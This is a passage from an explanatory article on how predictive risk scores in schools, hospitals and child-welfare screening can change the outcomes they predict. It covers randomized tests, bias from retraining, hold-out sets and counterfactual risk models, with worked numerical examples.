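A score can accurately identify pupils who are likely to drop out, but it changes outcomes only if someone responds with help that works. Suppose the high-risk label leads schools to tutor one in five labelled pupils, and tutoring raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points. Even if every score is correct, the label raises the graduation rate among labelled pupils by 2 percentage points. If schools ignore the label, it has no effect on graduation, even though the score is just as good at identifying who will drop out.

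The threshold comparison could also have missed some of the ways schools used the scores. The department let schools choose their own cut-offs, and a counsellor who worked down the list by score would have treated pupils just above and just below 78.5 alike. In either case, the scores could have affected who graduated without causing a jump at the official cut-off. Schools may also have helped pupils labelled moderate-risk, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

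The label might also have harmed students. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a "Predicted" Life* (2023), two Black students from Wisconsin argue that being called "high risk" discourages pupils who are already struggling. They also report that many students were surprised that the system existed. Any harm may therefore have come mostly from staff expecting less of these pupils, as the biased managers in the French grocery chain seem to have done with minority cashiers. The estimated effect combines any such harm with any benefit from extra help.

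### Knowing the school instead of the pupil

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on facts about pupils and their surroundings, and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local income. They compared the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted dropout risk under each model. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

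The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils per grade, so 11% of a grade is roughly 7,150 pupils. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, about 360 more will graduate, whichever model chose the pupils. The school-level model chose few pupils who were almost certain to graduate anyway. If it had chosen many, individual information would have been necessary.

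This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups. The full model was better at ranking pupils, with an AUC about 0.08 higher. It could be worth using if some kinds of help work best for pupils with the lowest attendance or test scores. The researchers suggest the opposite is also plausible, because the pupils chosen by the school-level model were closer to graduating and might respond better to help. A school-level model also tends to overlook struggling pupils in good schools.

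The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold in a place like New York City. In later theoretical work, Ali Shirali, Abebe and Hardt found that allocating help generally does not require accurate individual predictions unless the budget is large and inequality is low, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Foundations of Computation* page.

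Helping whole schools does not remove the feedback, because a retrained model would learn that schools that received help have fewer dropouts.

### Assigning predictions at random

A more direct way to test for feedback is to assign predictions at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) describes how to do this. For each person, the institution picks one of two predictions with equal probability, acts on it and records the outcome. If the outcome rates in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions affect outcomes. Without random assignment, the rates could differ even if the predictions had no effect, because a good model gives different predictions to people who already differ in risk.

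Gower-Winter and Krempl also give a formula for how many people the test needs. Let α₀ and α₁ be the outcome rates under the two predictions, with N people in each group. A chi-squared test measures how far the results are from what we would expect if the prediction made no difference. If the observed rates equal the true ones, the test statistic is

χ² = 2N(α₀ − α₁)² / [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²].

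At the usual 5% significance level, the result is significant if the statistic is above 3.841. Setting χ² to that value and solving for N gives

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

For outcome rates of 40% and 36%, the top bracket is 0.9424 and the bottom bracket is 0.0032, so N is about 1,130 people per group.

A sample of 1,130 people per group gives only about an even chance of detecting the effect, though the paper presents it as the minimum needed to detect the effect reliably. At that size, the expected results put the test statistic exactly at the critical value. The actual statistic will fall below that value by chance about half the time, and the test will then miss a real effect.

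Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power). This requires replacing 3.841 (1.96²) with (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The extra 0.84 standard errors put the true effect far enough above the significance cutoff that the result is significant four times out of five. The test then needs about 2,300 people per group.

| Outcome rates | People per group for an even chance | People per group for 80% power |
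|---|---|---|
| 80% and 85% | 440 | 910 |
| 40% and 36% | 1,130 | 2,310 |
| 80% and 82% | 2,960 | 6,040 |
| 4.0% and 3.8% | 72,000 | 147,000 |

Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The last row uses the rates from the Dutch experiment on benefit reclamations, in which the agency e-mailed 6,747 people. That experiment was far too small to detect a difference of 0.2 points, so it could not rule out an effect of the e-mails.

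Going by the first row, Wisconsin would have had a much better chance of detecting an effect if it had randomised. If about 80% of pupils near the cut-off graduated without the label, randomly labelling half of the same 1,888 pupils would have given about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, compared with 30% for the threshold comparison. The threshold comparison is less precise because it must also estimate how graduation rises with the score on each side of the cut-off.

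Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data, but the effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000.

The test can also miss an effect that differs between groups of students. If a high-risk label helps some boys graduate but discourages an equal number of girls from graduating, the overall graduation rate will be the same with or without the label. Researchers can run the test separately for boys and girls, but they then need enough students in each group. For a dropout score, they would also have to wait at least four years for the results.

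### When randomising is acceptable and what can replace it

Assigning predictions completely at random means giving some people predictions that the institution believes are false. A pupil who is very likely to drop out could be labelled low-risk and miss out on help. Randomising is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the intervention works, or when there isn't enough help for everyone who needs it and a lottery is a fair way to share it. It is much harder to justify when a random prediction could send someone to jail or deny them a treatment known to work.

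An institution can limit the risk by randomising only near the cut-off, where the model's prediction is least certain. Wisconsin gave about 6% of pupils a moderate-risk label, or roughly 3,900 in each grade. If every district had taken part, giving a random half of one year's group the high-risk label would have been more than enough to detect a 5-point effect. Detecting a 2-point effect would have taken just over three years of pupils. Like the threshold comparison, this experiment would provide no evidence about pupils far from the cut-off.

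A trial can also leave the predictions alone and randomise whether staff see them or whether pupils get help. Showing staff the scores of only some people, as Dane County did with its judge, measures the effect of using the score. Randomly offering tutoring to pupils with similar scores measures the effect of tutoring, which the school needs to know to estimate how pupils would do without it. If tutoring works but showing staff the score makes no difference, the score is probably not getting tutoring to the right pupils.

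Education officials can also randomise whole schools, which avoids treating classmates differently. In one US trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, about half of the schools introduced an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not change. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also cites the trial as evidence that these systems can reduce course failure. The trial was too short to measure the effect on graduation. Randomising schools also requires more pupils than the formula suggests, because pupils at the same school tend to have similar outcomes.

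If an institution plans to eventually give every school the system, it can choose at random which schools start first. Where randomising is unacceptable, researchers can use a threshold or leniency comparison. An institution can also exempt some people from the score, so that their outcomes show what happens without it.

Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to use a model at all if its effect is too subtle to detect with an affordable or ethical trial, or by any other method. This seems too strict for a dropout score, since an effect too small to find among thousands of pupils would barely change their ranking after retraining. Their argument is more persuasive when the outcome is death, because an increase of 0.2 percentage points would mean two more deaths per 1,000 patients.

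## Hospital risk scores: when accuracy rises as patients do worse

After doctors start using a score that predicts patients' risk of death, the usual check is whether it still predicts well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that this check can be badly misleading, because a score can become better at ranking patients when its use harms some of them.

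### How withholding treatment can raise the AUC

Suppose a hospital gives the same treatment to two groups of 100 patients. In group A 40 die, and in group B 20 die. A score flags everyone in group A as high-risk, so it flags 40 of the 60 patients who die and 60 of the 140 who survive. For a score with only two levels, counting ties as half,

AUC = ½ × (1 + 40/60 − 60/140) ≈ 0.62.

The table shows what happens to the AUC if the hospital acts on the score in different ways.

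| Response to the score | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Deaths overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.62 |
| Withhold treatment from A | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Give A extra care | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Give B extra care | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 0.75 |

Withholding treatment from group A causes 30 more deaths and makes the score look much more accurate. Extra care for group A saves 20 lives, but the score then ranks patients no better than chance, because the two groups have the same death rate. The last row has the same AUC as the second but half as many deaths. The AUC depends on how far apart the groups' death rates are, so it can rise because one group got worse or because the other got better.

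Doctors sometimes withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook, usually because the treatment is scarce or hard to bear. The paper cites the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, meant to spare patients aggressive treatment that probably won't help them. It also describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited. Those patients die sooner, which makes growth rate a better predictor of survival than before.

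### When a change in AUC means harm

The formal result covers a simple case in which the score uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. Before the hospital adopts the score, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the patients on one side of a cut-off, and the mix of patients stays the same. In the paper, a score is harmful if a group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after adoption. "Self-fulfilling" usually means that a prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely.

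Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one of the two groups. If the gap between their outcomes widens, either the group with the better outlook improved or the other group got worse. Anyone who knows the old and new policies can work out which group changed, and so whether the change did harm.

| Who got the treatment before | Who gets it now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
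| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

In some simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Real hospitals are more complicated than the theorem assumes. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a score is introduced, scores use many features, and the mix of patients changes. The paper leaves the first two complications to later work and recommends the table only for checking afterwards whether a score that nobody tested properly did harm.

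### What monitoring can show

Calibration is more informative than the AUC in this example. A score fitted to the old records gives group A a 40% risk of death. If 70% or 20% of the group then die, a calibration check shows that the death rate has changed, and in which direction. The paper also proves that a score which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients. If the prediction for a group matches its death rate in both periods, the death rate hasn't changed. Either the group's treatment stayed the same, or it changed and had no effect.

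However, poor calibration can be a sign of success, as with the hospital's follow-up visits. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, which doctors then prevent. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians follow it closely and the model then seems to get worse, the treatment may be working. Good calibration doesn't show that a score is helping, either. In the example of groups A and B, recalibrating group A's risk from 40% to 70% would restore calibration but leave the harmful policy in place.

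So accuracy after deployment can show whether a score still describes patients under the care they now receive, but not whether that care is better than what they received before. Death rates are a more direct measure of improvement, but they can also change because of a new drug or a bad flu season. The most reliable test is a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen wards, hospitals or teams receive the score, as schools did in the US trial of early warning systems. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

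According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency recommends monitoring models after deployment, but mostly for predictive performance.

### Why refitting biases the score

The problem gets worse when developers use the new records to update the score. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give a formal account. They divide what determines a patient's risk into facts that doctors can't change, such as age (s), recorded facts that they can change, such as prescriptions (a), and unrecorded facts (l). The chance of the bad outcome is f(s, a, l). The first version of the score, fitted before anyone acts on it, is

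ρ₀(s, a) = average of f(s, a, l) over the unrecorded facts.

Doctors see the score and act, which changes a to a′ and l to l′. The patient's outcome now depends on the new values, but the developers still have only the old ones on file. The next version is therefore

ρ₁(s, a) = average of f(s, a′, l′).

The update pairs facts from before the intervention with an outcome from after it. Suppose a drug makes emergency admission more likely, and the first score accurately reflects this. Doctors then take high-scoring patients off the drug, and fewer of them are admitted. The records still list these patients as taking it, so the refitted score underestimates the drug's danger. More data would not remove this bias, which Liley and colleagues find even when each version of the score fits its records perfectly.

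They also show that fitting the model with a better method can lower its measured performance once doctors act on the results. A hospital comparing the two versions might then reject the better one.

### One type of patient through two updates

Consider patients who have a 50% risk of a heart attack without extra care. Doctors give more care to patients with higher scores, and each 10 points of score lowers the actual risk by 8 points:

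actual risk = 50% − 0.8 × score.

The developers refit the score after each round, using only the latest records.

| Version | Records used to fit it | Score | Actual risk once doctors act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before any score | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | Made under version 1 | 10% | 42% |
| 3 | Made under version 2 | 42% | 16.4% |
| Limit | Made under itself | 27.8% | 27.8% |

The first version does the most good. The first update makes these patients look safe, so they lose most of their care and their risk quadruples. The second update restores much of the care. With later versions, the risk swings by smaller amounts and settles at 27.8%. The score is then accurate, but the patients are almost three times as likely to have a heart attack as under the first version.

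Liley and colleagues prove that when higher scores always bring more help, each type of patient has exactly one score that retraining would leave unchanged. The score never settles there if the actual risk falls by a point or more for each extra point of score near it, and it ends up alternating between two values. The general conditions for retraining to converge are similar. Even if the score settles, it may not lead to the best use of the available care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. A stable score of about 30% would bring a milder intervention than the patient needs.

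### False alarms that the records confirm

Refitting has a different effect when a high score leads doctors to give up on a patient. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when an imperfect model changes clinicians' decisions. According to the summary in *Actions Have Consequences*, the model's false positive rate rises if clinicians rely too heavily on it and it later trains on those cases. In the researchers' setup, a prediction changes the outcome only if it is wrong.

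Decisions about palliative care show how a model could appear more accurate as patients do worse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with curative treatment and 100 would die regardless. A model wrongly predicts death for 45 of the 900. Their doctors stop curative treatment, and all 45 die. The records now contain 145 deaths, and the 45 false alarms count as correct predictions. The next version, trained on these records, learns to predict death for similar patients and makes new mistakes as well.

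As with the hiring model, only one kind of mistake tends to get corrected. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, doctors continue treatment and discover the error when the patient dies. But if they stop treatment because the model wrongly predicts death, they can no longer observe whether the patient would have survived with it.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so none of them get ECMO and all die. After refitting, the model predicts 0% for this group. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to be worthwhile for these patients, but the hospital has no way of finding out.

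The loss of evidence matters even if no one dies because of the prediction. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction was right and did not change the outcome. But the doctors cannot learn from the death whether treatment could have worked.

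These cases show what can happen, but there is much less evidence of how often it does. The ECMO and radiotherapy examples are hypothetical, and the harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 were simulated.

### Hold-out sets

Liley and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a hold-out set, which is a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the score did not exist, and developers fit the next version to them alone. In the heart attack example, half of the held-out patients would have a heart attack, so version 2 would again give this type of patient a score of 50%. Patients outside the hold-out set would still get the care that reduces their risk to 10%.

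Held-out patients still receive ordinary care, so their outcomes show the risk under that care, which may be lower than the risk with no treatment. The risk under ordinary care is usually the right one to use when deciding who needs extra care.

The group has to be chosen at random. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a bleak forecast. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to use patients who received a score but no intervention. Neither group is a random sample, because doctors chose whom to treat, just as judges choose which high-scoring defendants to release.

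To choose the size of the hold-out set, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues minimise the total cost

ℓ(n) = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n).

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to n held-out cases. A larger hold-out set leaves more people without a score but makes the score more accurate for everyone else. At the best size, the cost of holding out one more person equals the total gain to the other patients.

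They apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, N is 400,000. They estimate that the best hold-out set has 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. With a set of that size, they expect about 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia over five years. A second method gives 13,313 women and almost the same number of cases, so the exact size makes little difference. They advise choosing too many women over too few, because too small a set makes the score worse for everybody.

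The paper's figures suggest that about 2.2–2.4% of the women held out would develop pre-eclampsia, compared with about 2.0% of the rest. That is roughly 15 to 30 extra cases among the 10,271 women held out, while using the score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases in the whole population. These estimates depend on synthetic data, because the original records are not public, and on how well aspirin works. The paper's formulas assume that aspirin removes 63% of the risk, but according to the text it leaves 63%. If the text is right, both the benefit and the harm would be smaller.

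Larger populations need to hold out a smaller share of patients. If the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best hold-out size n grows with the square root of the population size N. By that rule, a country with four times as many pregnancies as in the pre-eclampsia example would hold out 1.3% of them, while a hospital group with 10,000 pregnancies would hold out about 16%.

### Objections to holding patients out

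A hold-out set denies some patients a useful score, which is hard to justify to them, as Liley and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed the idea. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse overall, because an outdated or biased score is inaccurate for every patient, while a hold-out set confines the harm to a few. They prove that if risks drift over time, the total harm from never updating the score, or from refitting it on records its use has affected, grows at least in proportion to the population size N. With hold-out sets and suitably frequent updates, the total harm grows only as N^(2/3), so a population eight times larger has four times the harm.

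This reply is convincing for pre-eclampsia, where being held out raises a woman's risk by a few tenths of a percentage point. It is much less convincing for the heart attack example, where holding out 100 patients would cause about 40 extra heart attacks. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable in some settings, where developers must make do with a less accurate score. They consider hold-out sets easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay.

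Hold-out sets can also fail in practice. Doctors who have used a score for years may learn which patients it flags and treat held-out patients the same way. A hospital could prevent this by assigning some doctors only held-out patients, but would then need enough doctors in each group to average out differences in skill. Hospitals also use several scores at once, so a patient held out of a sepsis score might still get early antibiotics because a separate score predicted kidney failure.

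Developers can avoid using a holdout group by modelling untreated risk from records of past care, but they must then make strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. They could also fix in advance what doctors must do at each score, which would make it easier to separate the effect of the intervention from the patient's own risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that this would remove doctors' discretion and, in the United Kingdom, bring the score under medical device regulation.

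### Scotland's emergency admission score

Scotland's health service has used a score called SPARRA since 2006 to predict who will need emergency hospital care in the next 12 months. General practitioners can see their patients' scores and use them to plan care. Version 3 ran without an update from 2013 to 2023. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes its replacement, trained on the records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018.

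Version 3 was in use throughout those years, and most of the records the researchers excluded were of people without a version 3 score. The training data therefore had no random hold-out set, although many doctors may never have looked at the scores. If doctors did prevent admissions among high-scoring patients, version 4 will underestimate how often similar patients would be admitted without that help. The researchers assume elsewhere in the paper that 20% of emergency admissions are avoidable. If doctors had prevented all of these in a group with a 50% risk, the recorded rate would have fallen only to 40%, and the real effect is probably much smaller.

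Version 4 had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for version 3. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked most at risk, about 4,000 more were admitted in version 4's group. Feedback could have exaggerated this improvement. Doctors had been warned about the people at the top of version 3's list, so any admissions those warnings prevented would make version 3 look less accurate.

The researchers also tested how quickly a model goes out of date. They fitted one to data from 2014 and used it, unchanged, to calculate new scores from patients' latest records up to May 2017. Its accuracy did not decline significantly. Scores that were calculated once and never updated did become less accurate, so doctors still needed regular updates from the same model. Where risks change this slowly, developers can leave a model unchanged for several years, which postpones both the bias from refitting and the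 need for a holdout group.

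## Child-welfare screening: predicting risk without intervention

Developers can also avoid the bias from refitting by having the model predict a person's untreated risk, meaning what would happen if nobody intervened, rather than the outcome that will be recorded. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, using calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

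### Choosing which calls to investigate

US hotlines receive over 4 million calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect. For each call, a worker either "screens in" the family, which opens an investigation, or screens it out. Allegheny County takes about 15,000 calls a year and cannot investigate them all, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). An investigation burdens a family, but failing to open one can end in a child's death.

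Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County have used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes its first version. One model predicted re-referral, meaning another call about the same child, and a second predicted placement outside the home. Workers saw a single score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gave any child on the call.

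The county's decision can affect both labels, re-referral and placement. An investigation may bring help that makes another call less likely, but it can also lead to a child's removal. The same score could therefore be self-defeating for re-referral and self-fulfilling for placement.

### Three targets and three families

Let A be 1 if the county investigates a family and 0 if it does not, and let π be the share of families with the same record that the county investigates. A model could estimate any of the following.

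- Risk under past practice is the re-referral rate on file. It mixes the rates with and without an investigation, in the proportions π and 1 − π.
- Untreated risk is the chance of re-referral if the county does not investigate.
- Benefit is the untreated risk minus the risk with an investigation.

The table gives invented figures for three families, assuming that the county chose at random among families with the same record.

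| Family | Similar families investigated | Risk if investigated | Risk under past practice | Untreated risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed | 20% | 45% | **49%** | 50% | 5 points |
| Stone | 75% | 40% | 45% | **60%** | 20 points |
| Walsh | 50% | 10% | 25% | 40% | **30 points** |

Each target puts a different family first. Suppose there are 100 families of each kind and the county can investigate only 100 in total. If it ranks families by risk under past practice, it investigates those like the Reeds and prevents 5 re-referrals. It would prevent 20 if it ranked them by untreated risk and 30 if it ranked them by benefit.

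Risk under past practice performs worst here. It ranks the Stones below the Reeds only because families like the Stones are usually investigated.

Ranking by benefit also has a drawback, because it passes over the Stones, who are in the most danger. Coston and colleagues note that child-welfare agencies must respond whenever they have significant suspicion that a child is in present or impending danger, so they normally look for the riskiest cases. The natural thing to predict is therefore the risk a child faces without intervention.

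### Two models, and three ways to compare them

Coston and colleagues had records of more than 30,000 calls, with over 1,000 features covering the allegation, the call worker's ratings of risk and danger, and the family's history with county services and the courts. They used re-referral within six months as the label instead of placement, because the county observes placement only for families it investigates, so placement records cannot be used to learn what happens without an investigation.

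Researchers trained an ordinary model on all the calls and a counterfactual model only on the calls that workers had screened out. Both models can score any family. The choice of test determined which model looked better.

| Outcomes used to test the models | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes for all calls | Ordinary model looks better |
| Recorded outcomes for screened-out calls only | No clear difference |
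| Estimated untreated outcomes for all calls | Counterfactual model looks better |

Testing on all recorded outcomes measures how well a model predicts the results of past practice. A correct score of 60% for the Stones would look too high, because only 45% of such families are re-referred. Testing on screened-out calls avoids this problem but leaves out the families that workers chose to investigate, who often have longer histories.

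### The doubly robust correction

To test the models on everyone, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to investigated families without an investigation. Their method gives each family the value

μ₀(x) + 1[A = 0] · (Y − μ₀(x)) / (1 − π(x)).

- μ₀(x) is a model's estimate of the untreated risk for a family with recorded facts x.
- 1[A = 0] is 1 if the county did not investigate the family and 0 if it did.
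- Y − μ₀(x) is the model's error, where Y is 1 if the family was re-referred and 0 if not.
- 1 − π(x) is the chance that the county leaves such a family alone. Dividing by it makes each uninvestigated family also stand in for similar families that the county investigated.

Suppose the model estimates the untreated risk of families like the Stones at 40% when it is actually 60%. The county investigates 75% of them, so 1 − π(x) is 0.25.

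For an investigated family, the second term is zero and the value is just the model's estimate, 0.40. For an uninvestigated family with a re-referral, it is

0.40 + (1 − 0.40)/0.25 = 2.80.

For an uninvestigated family without one, it is 0.40 − 0.40/0.25 = −1.20. These values are not probabilities, and only their averages mean anything. Among 100 such families, the county investigates 75, and 15 of the other 25 are re-referred. The average is

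(75 × 0.40 + 15 × 2.80 − 10 × 1.20)/100 = 0.60,

which is the true untreated risk, even though the model was 20 points too low.

The method is called doubly robust because the average is right if either μ₀ or π is right. If the model had correctly predicted 60% but the analyst thought the county investigated only half of these families, the errors among uninvestigated families would cancel out and the average would still be 60%. With both mistakes, the average would be 50%.

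To check calibration, an analyst averages these values over everyone whose score falls in a given range and compares the result with the scores.

### What the comparison found

By this test, the counterfactual model was well calibrated and ranked families better than the ordinary model, which underestimated risk without intervention. But the test's correction relies on the same assumptions as the counterfactual model, so the result is not independent proof. Coston and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on simulated data, where they knew both potential outcomes. The doubly robust test gave the most accurate results, while testing on recorded outcomes led to the wrong choice of model.

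They also compared the models with social workers' later decisions. After an investigation, workers may offer the family services or place a child outside the home. If workers judge risk reasonably well, predicted risk should be lowest for screened-out families and highest for those whose children they placed. The counterfactual model's predictions followed this pattern, but the ordinary model rated more of the screened-out families as high-risk than of any other group.

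If the county had used the ordinary model to screen in half of all calls, it would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, about as many as if it had chosen at random. With the counterfactual model, it would have screened out 27% of them. For predicting placement, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48 and the counterfactual model 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. An AUC of 0.62 is modest, though neither model was trained to predict placement. This check uses the workers' judgement as a guide to risk, so it can't show whether either model would correct their mistakes.

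### Fairness measured on the wrong outcome

Fairness tests also usually rely on recorded outcomes. Coston and colleagues give the example of a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail an exam without tutoring, and a model flags exactly those 80 pupils. Twenty of the flagged boys get tutoring and pass. In the records, 20 of the 80 boys who passed count as false alarms, a rate of 25%, compared with none of the 60 girls who passed. The model looks unfair to boys, although it correctly predicted how every pupil would do without tutoring.

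The researchers examined three common standards of fairness: equal outcome rates, equally reliable predictions and equal error rates. They proved that meeting a standard on recorded outcomes guarantees meeting it on the outcomes that would occur without intervention only if certain differences between the groups cancel exactly. Exact cancellation is unlikely where agencies intervene more often in one group than in another at the same level of risk, as research suggests they do with Black families.

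In the Allegheny data, the counterfactual model looked poorly calibrated by race when tested against recorded outcomes. This was because the county was more likely to investigate Black families, which lowered their recorded re-referral rate. On the doubly robust test, the counterfactual model was well calibrated for both Black and white families, while the ordinary model underestimated risk for both.

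Adjusting a model for fairness on recorded outcomes can make it less fair. In one simulation, two groups had the same untreated risk, but 71% of one and 40% of the other received an effective intervention. Before the adjustment, people who would have had the bad outcome without help received an average score of 50% in both groups. A standard method for equalizing error rates lowered that average to 42% in the group that got more help and 36% in the group that got less. An agency using the adjusted scores would have been more likely to overlook people in the group it already helped less. The researchers did not test this adjustment on the Allegheny data, where error rates were already similar across races.

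### Recorded reasons and untreated cases

Estimating untreated risk requires two main assumptions. The first is that the data include every factor that influences both a worker's decision to investigate and the outcome. Bail decisions often violate this assumption, but Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable in Allegheny, because their data include the type of allegation and the workers' own ratings.

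It would be harder to defend in the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills (2025) studied in *Better Together?*. The risk score there leaves out the current allegation because the text of calls never reaches the state's servers, but workers know the allegation when they decide whether to investigate. If they investigate the most alarming calls, the families they leave alone will be safer than their records suggest, and a model trained on those families with the score's inputs will underestimate untreated risk.

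The second assumption is that the county leaves at least some families of every kind uninvestigated. This is false for some calls, such as those about bodily injury or sexual abuse, which the law requires Allegheny to investigate. Developers can exclude these calls, since workers don't need a score to decide whether to investigate them.

The correction fails for high-scoring families if workers follow the score strictly. If the county investigated every family with a score of 18 or more, 1 − π(x) would be zero for those families and the correction would divide by zero. The new records would contain no untreated outcomes for the families the score is meant to identify, so developers would have to extrapolate from families with lower scores or keep using old data.

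The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. Suppose 1,000 families have an untreated risk of 60%. If the county investigates 75% of them, an estimate of the untreated rate from the other 250 has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If it investigates 99%, only 10 families remain and the standard error is about 15 points.

Allegheny's tool labelled a call a "mandatory screen-in" if a child's placement score was 18 or more, and workers then needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. Even so, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in only 66% of these calls, so the remaining third or so could still provide data on outcomes without intervention.

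These exceptions were not random, however. A technical fault had miscalculated some of the scores, and workers screened in only 57% of the calls that carried the label by mistake. They seem to have noticed from other information that the risk was lower. A model can account for that information if it was in the county's database, but the first assumption fails if workers only heard it on the phone. Random exemptions, as in a hospital's hold-out set, would satisfy both assumptions, but the county would have to randomly choose some children to leave in possible danger.

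Caseworkers may rarely follow risk scores strictly in practice. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones, but were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

### Why the retraining loop stops

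Investigating a family can change its recorded outcome but not its untreated risk. Suppose the county investigates 75% of families like the Stones if their score is above 50%, and 25% otherwise.

| Round | Ordinary score | Share investigated | Recorded re-referral rate | Re-referral rate among uninvestigated families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 55% | 60% |
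| 3 | 55% | 75% | 45% | 60% |

The ordinary score keeps switching between 45% and 55%. A model of untreated risk is trained on the last column, so every refit returns 60%. This model is performatively stable from the start, no matter how strongly investigations affect outcomes.

A manager who lowers the 60% score to match the recorded rate of 45% would restart the loop.

The loop also stops only if using the score doesn't change untreated risk in some other way. One way it might is by changing families' records. In Colorado, most of the score's predictive power comes from past involvement with child protection. If high scores lead to more investigations, more families will have one on their record, and a past investigation may become a weaker predictor of danger to a child. The model would then have to learn a new relationship between records and risk.

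What counts as "untreated" can also change. Grimon and Mills report that some screened-out families in the Colorado county still receive a visit or an offer of voluntary services. If the score affected which families got these, it would affect outcomes even among families recorded as uninvestigated.

Even without a feedback loop, the re-referral label can be a poor proxy for children's welfare, because it depends partly on who sees the family and how likely they are to report it. In a trial by Grimon and Mills, giving workers access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injury but had no detectable effect on re-referrals. They conclude that re-referral may be a noisy measure of children's welfare.

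### Whether to predict risk or find out what helps

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) object to building tools around prediction at all. They write about criminal justice, but their argument applies equally to child welfare. A score can identify who is likely to have a bad outcome without showing what would prevent it. Even perfect estimates of untreated risk would not show which families an investigation would help most.

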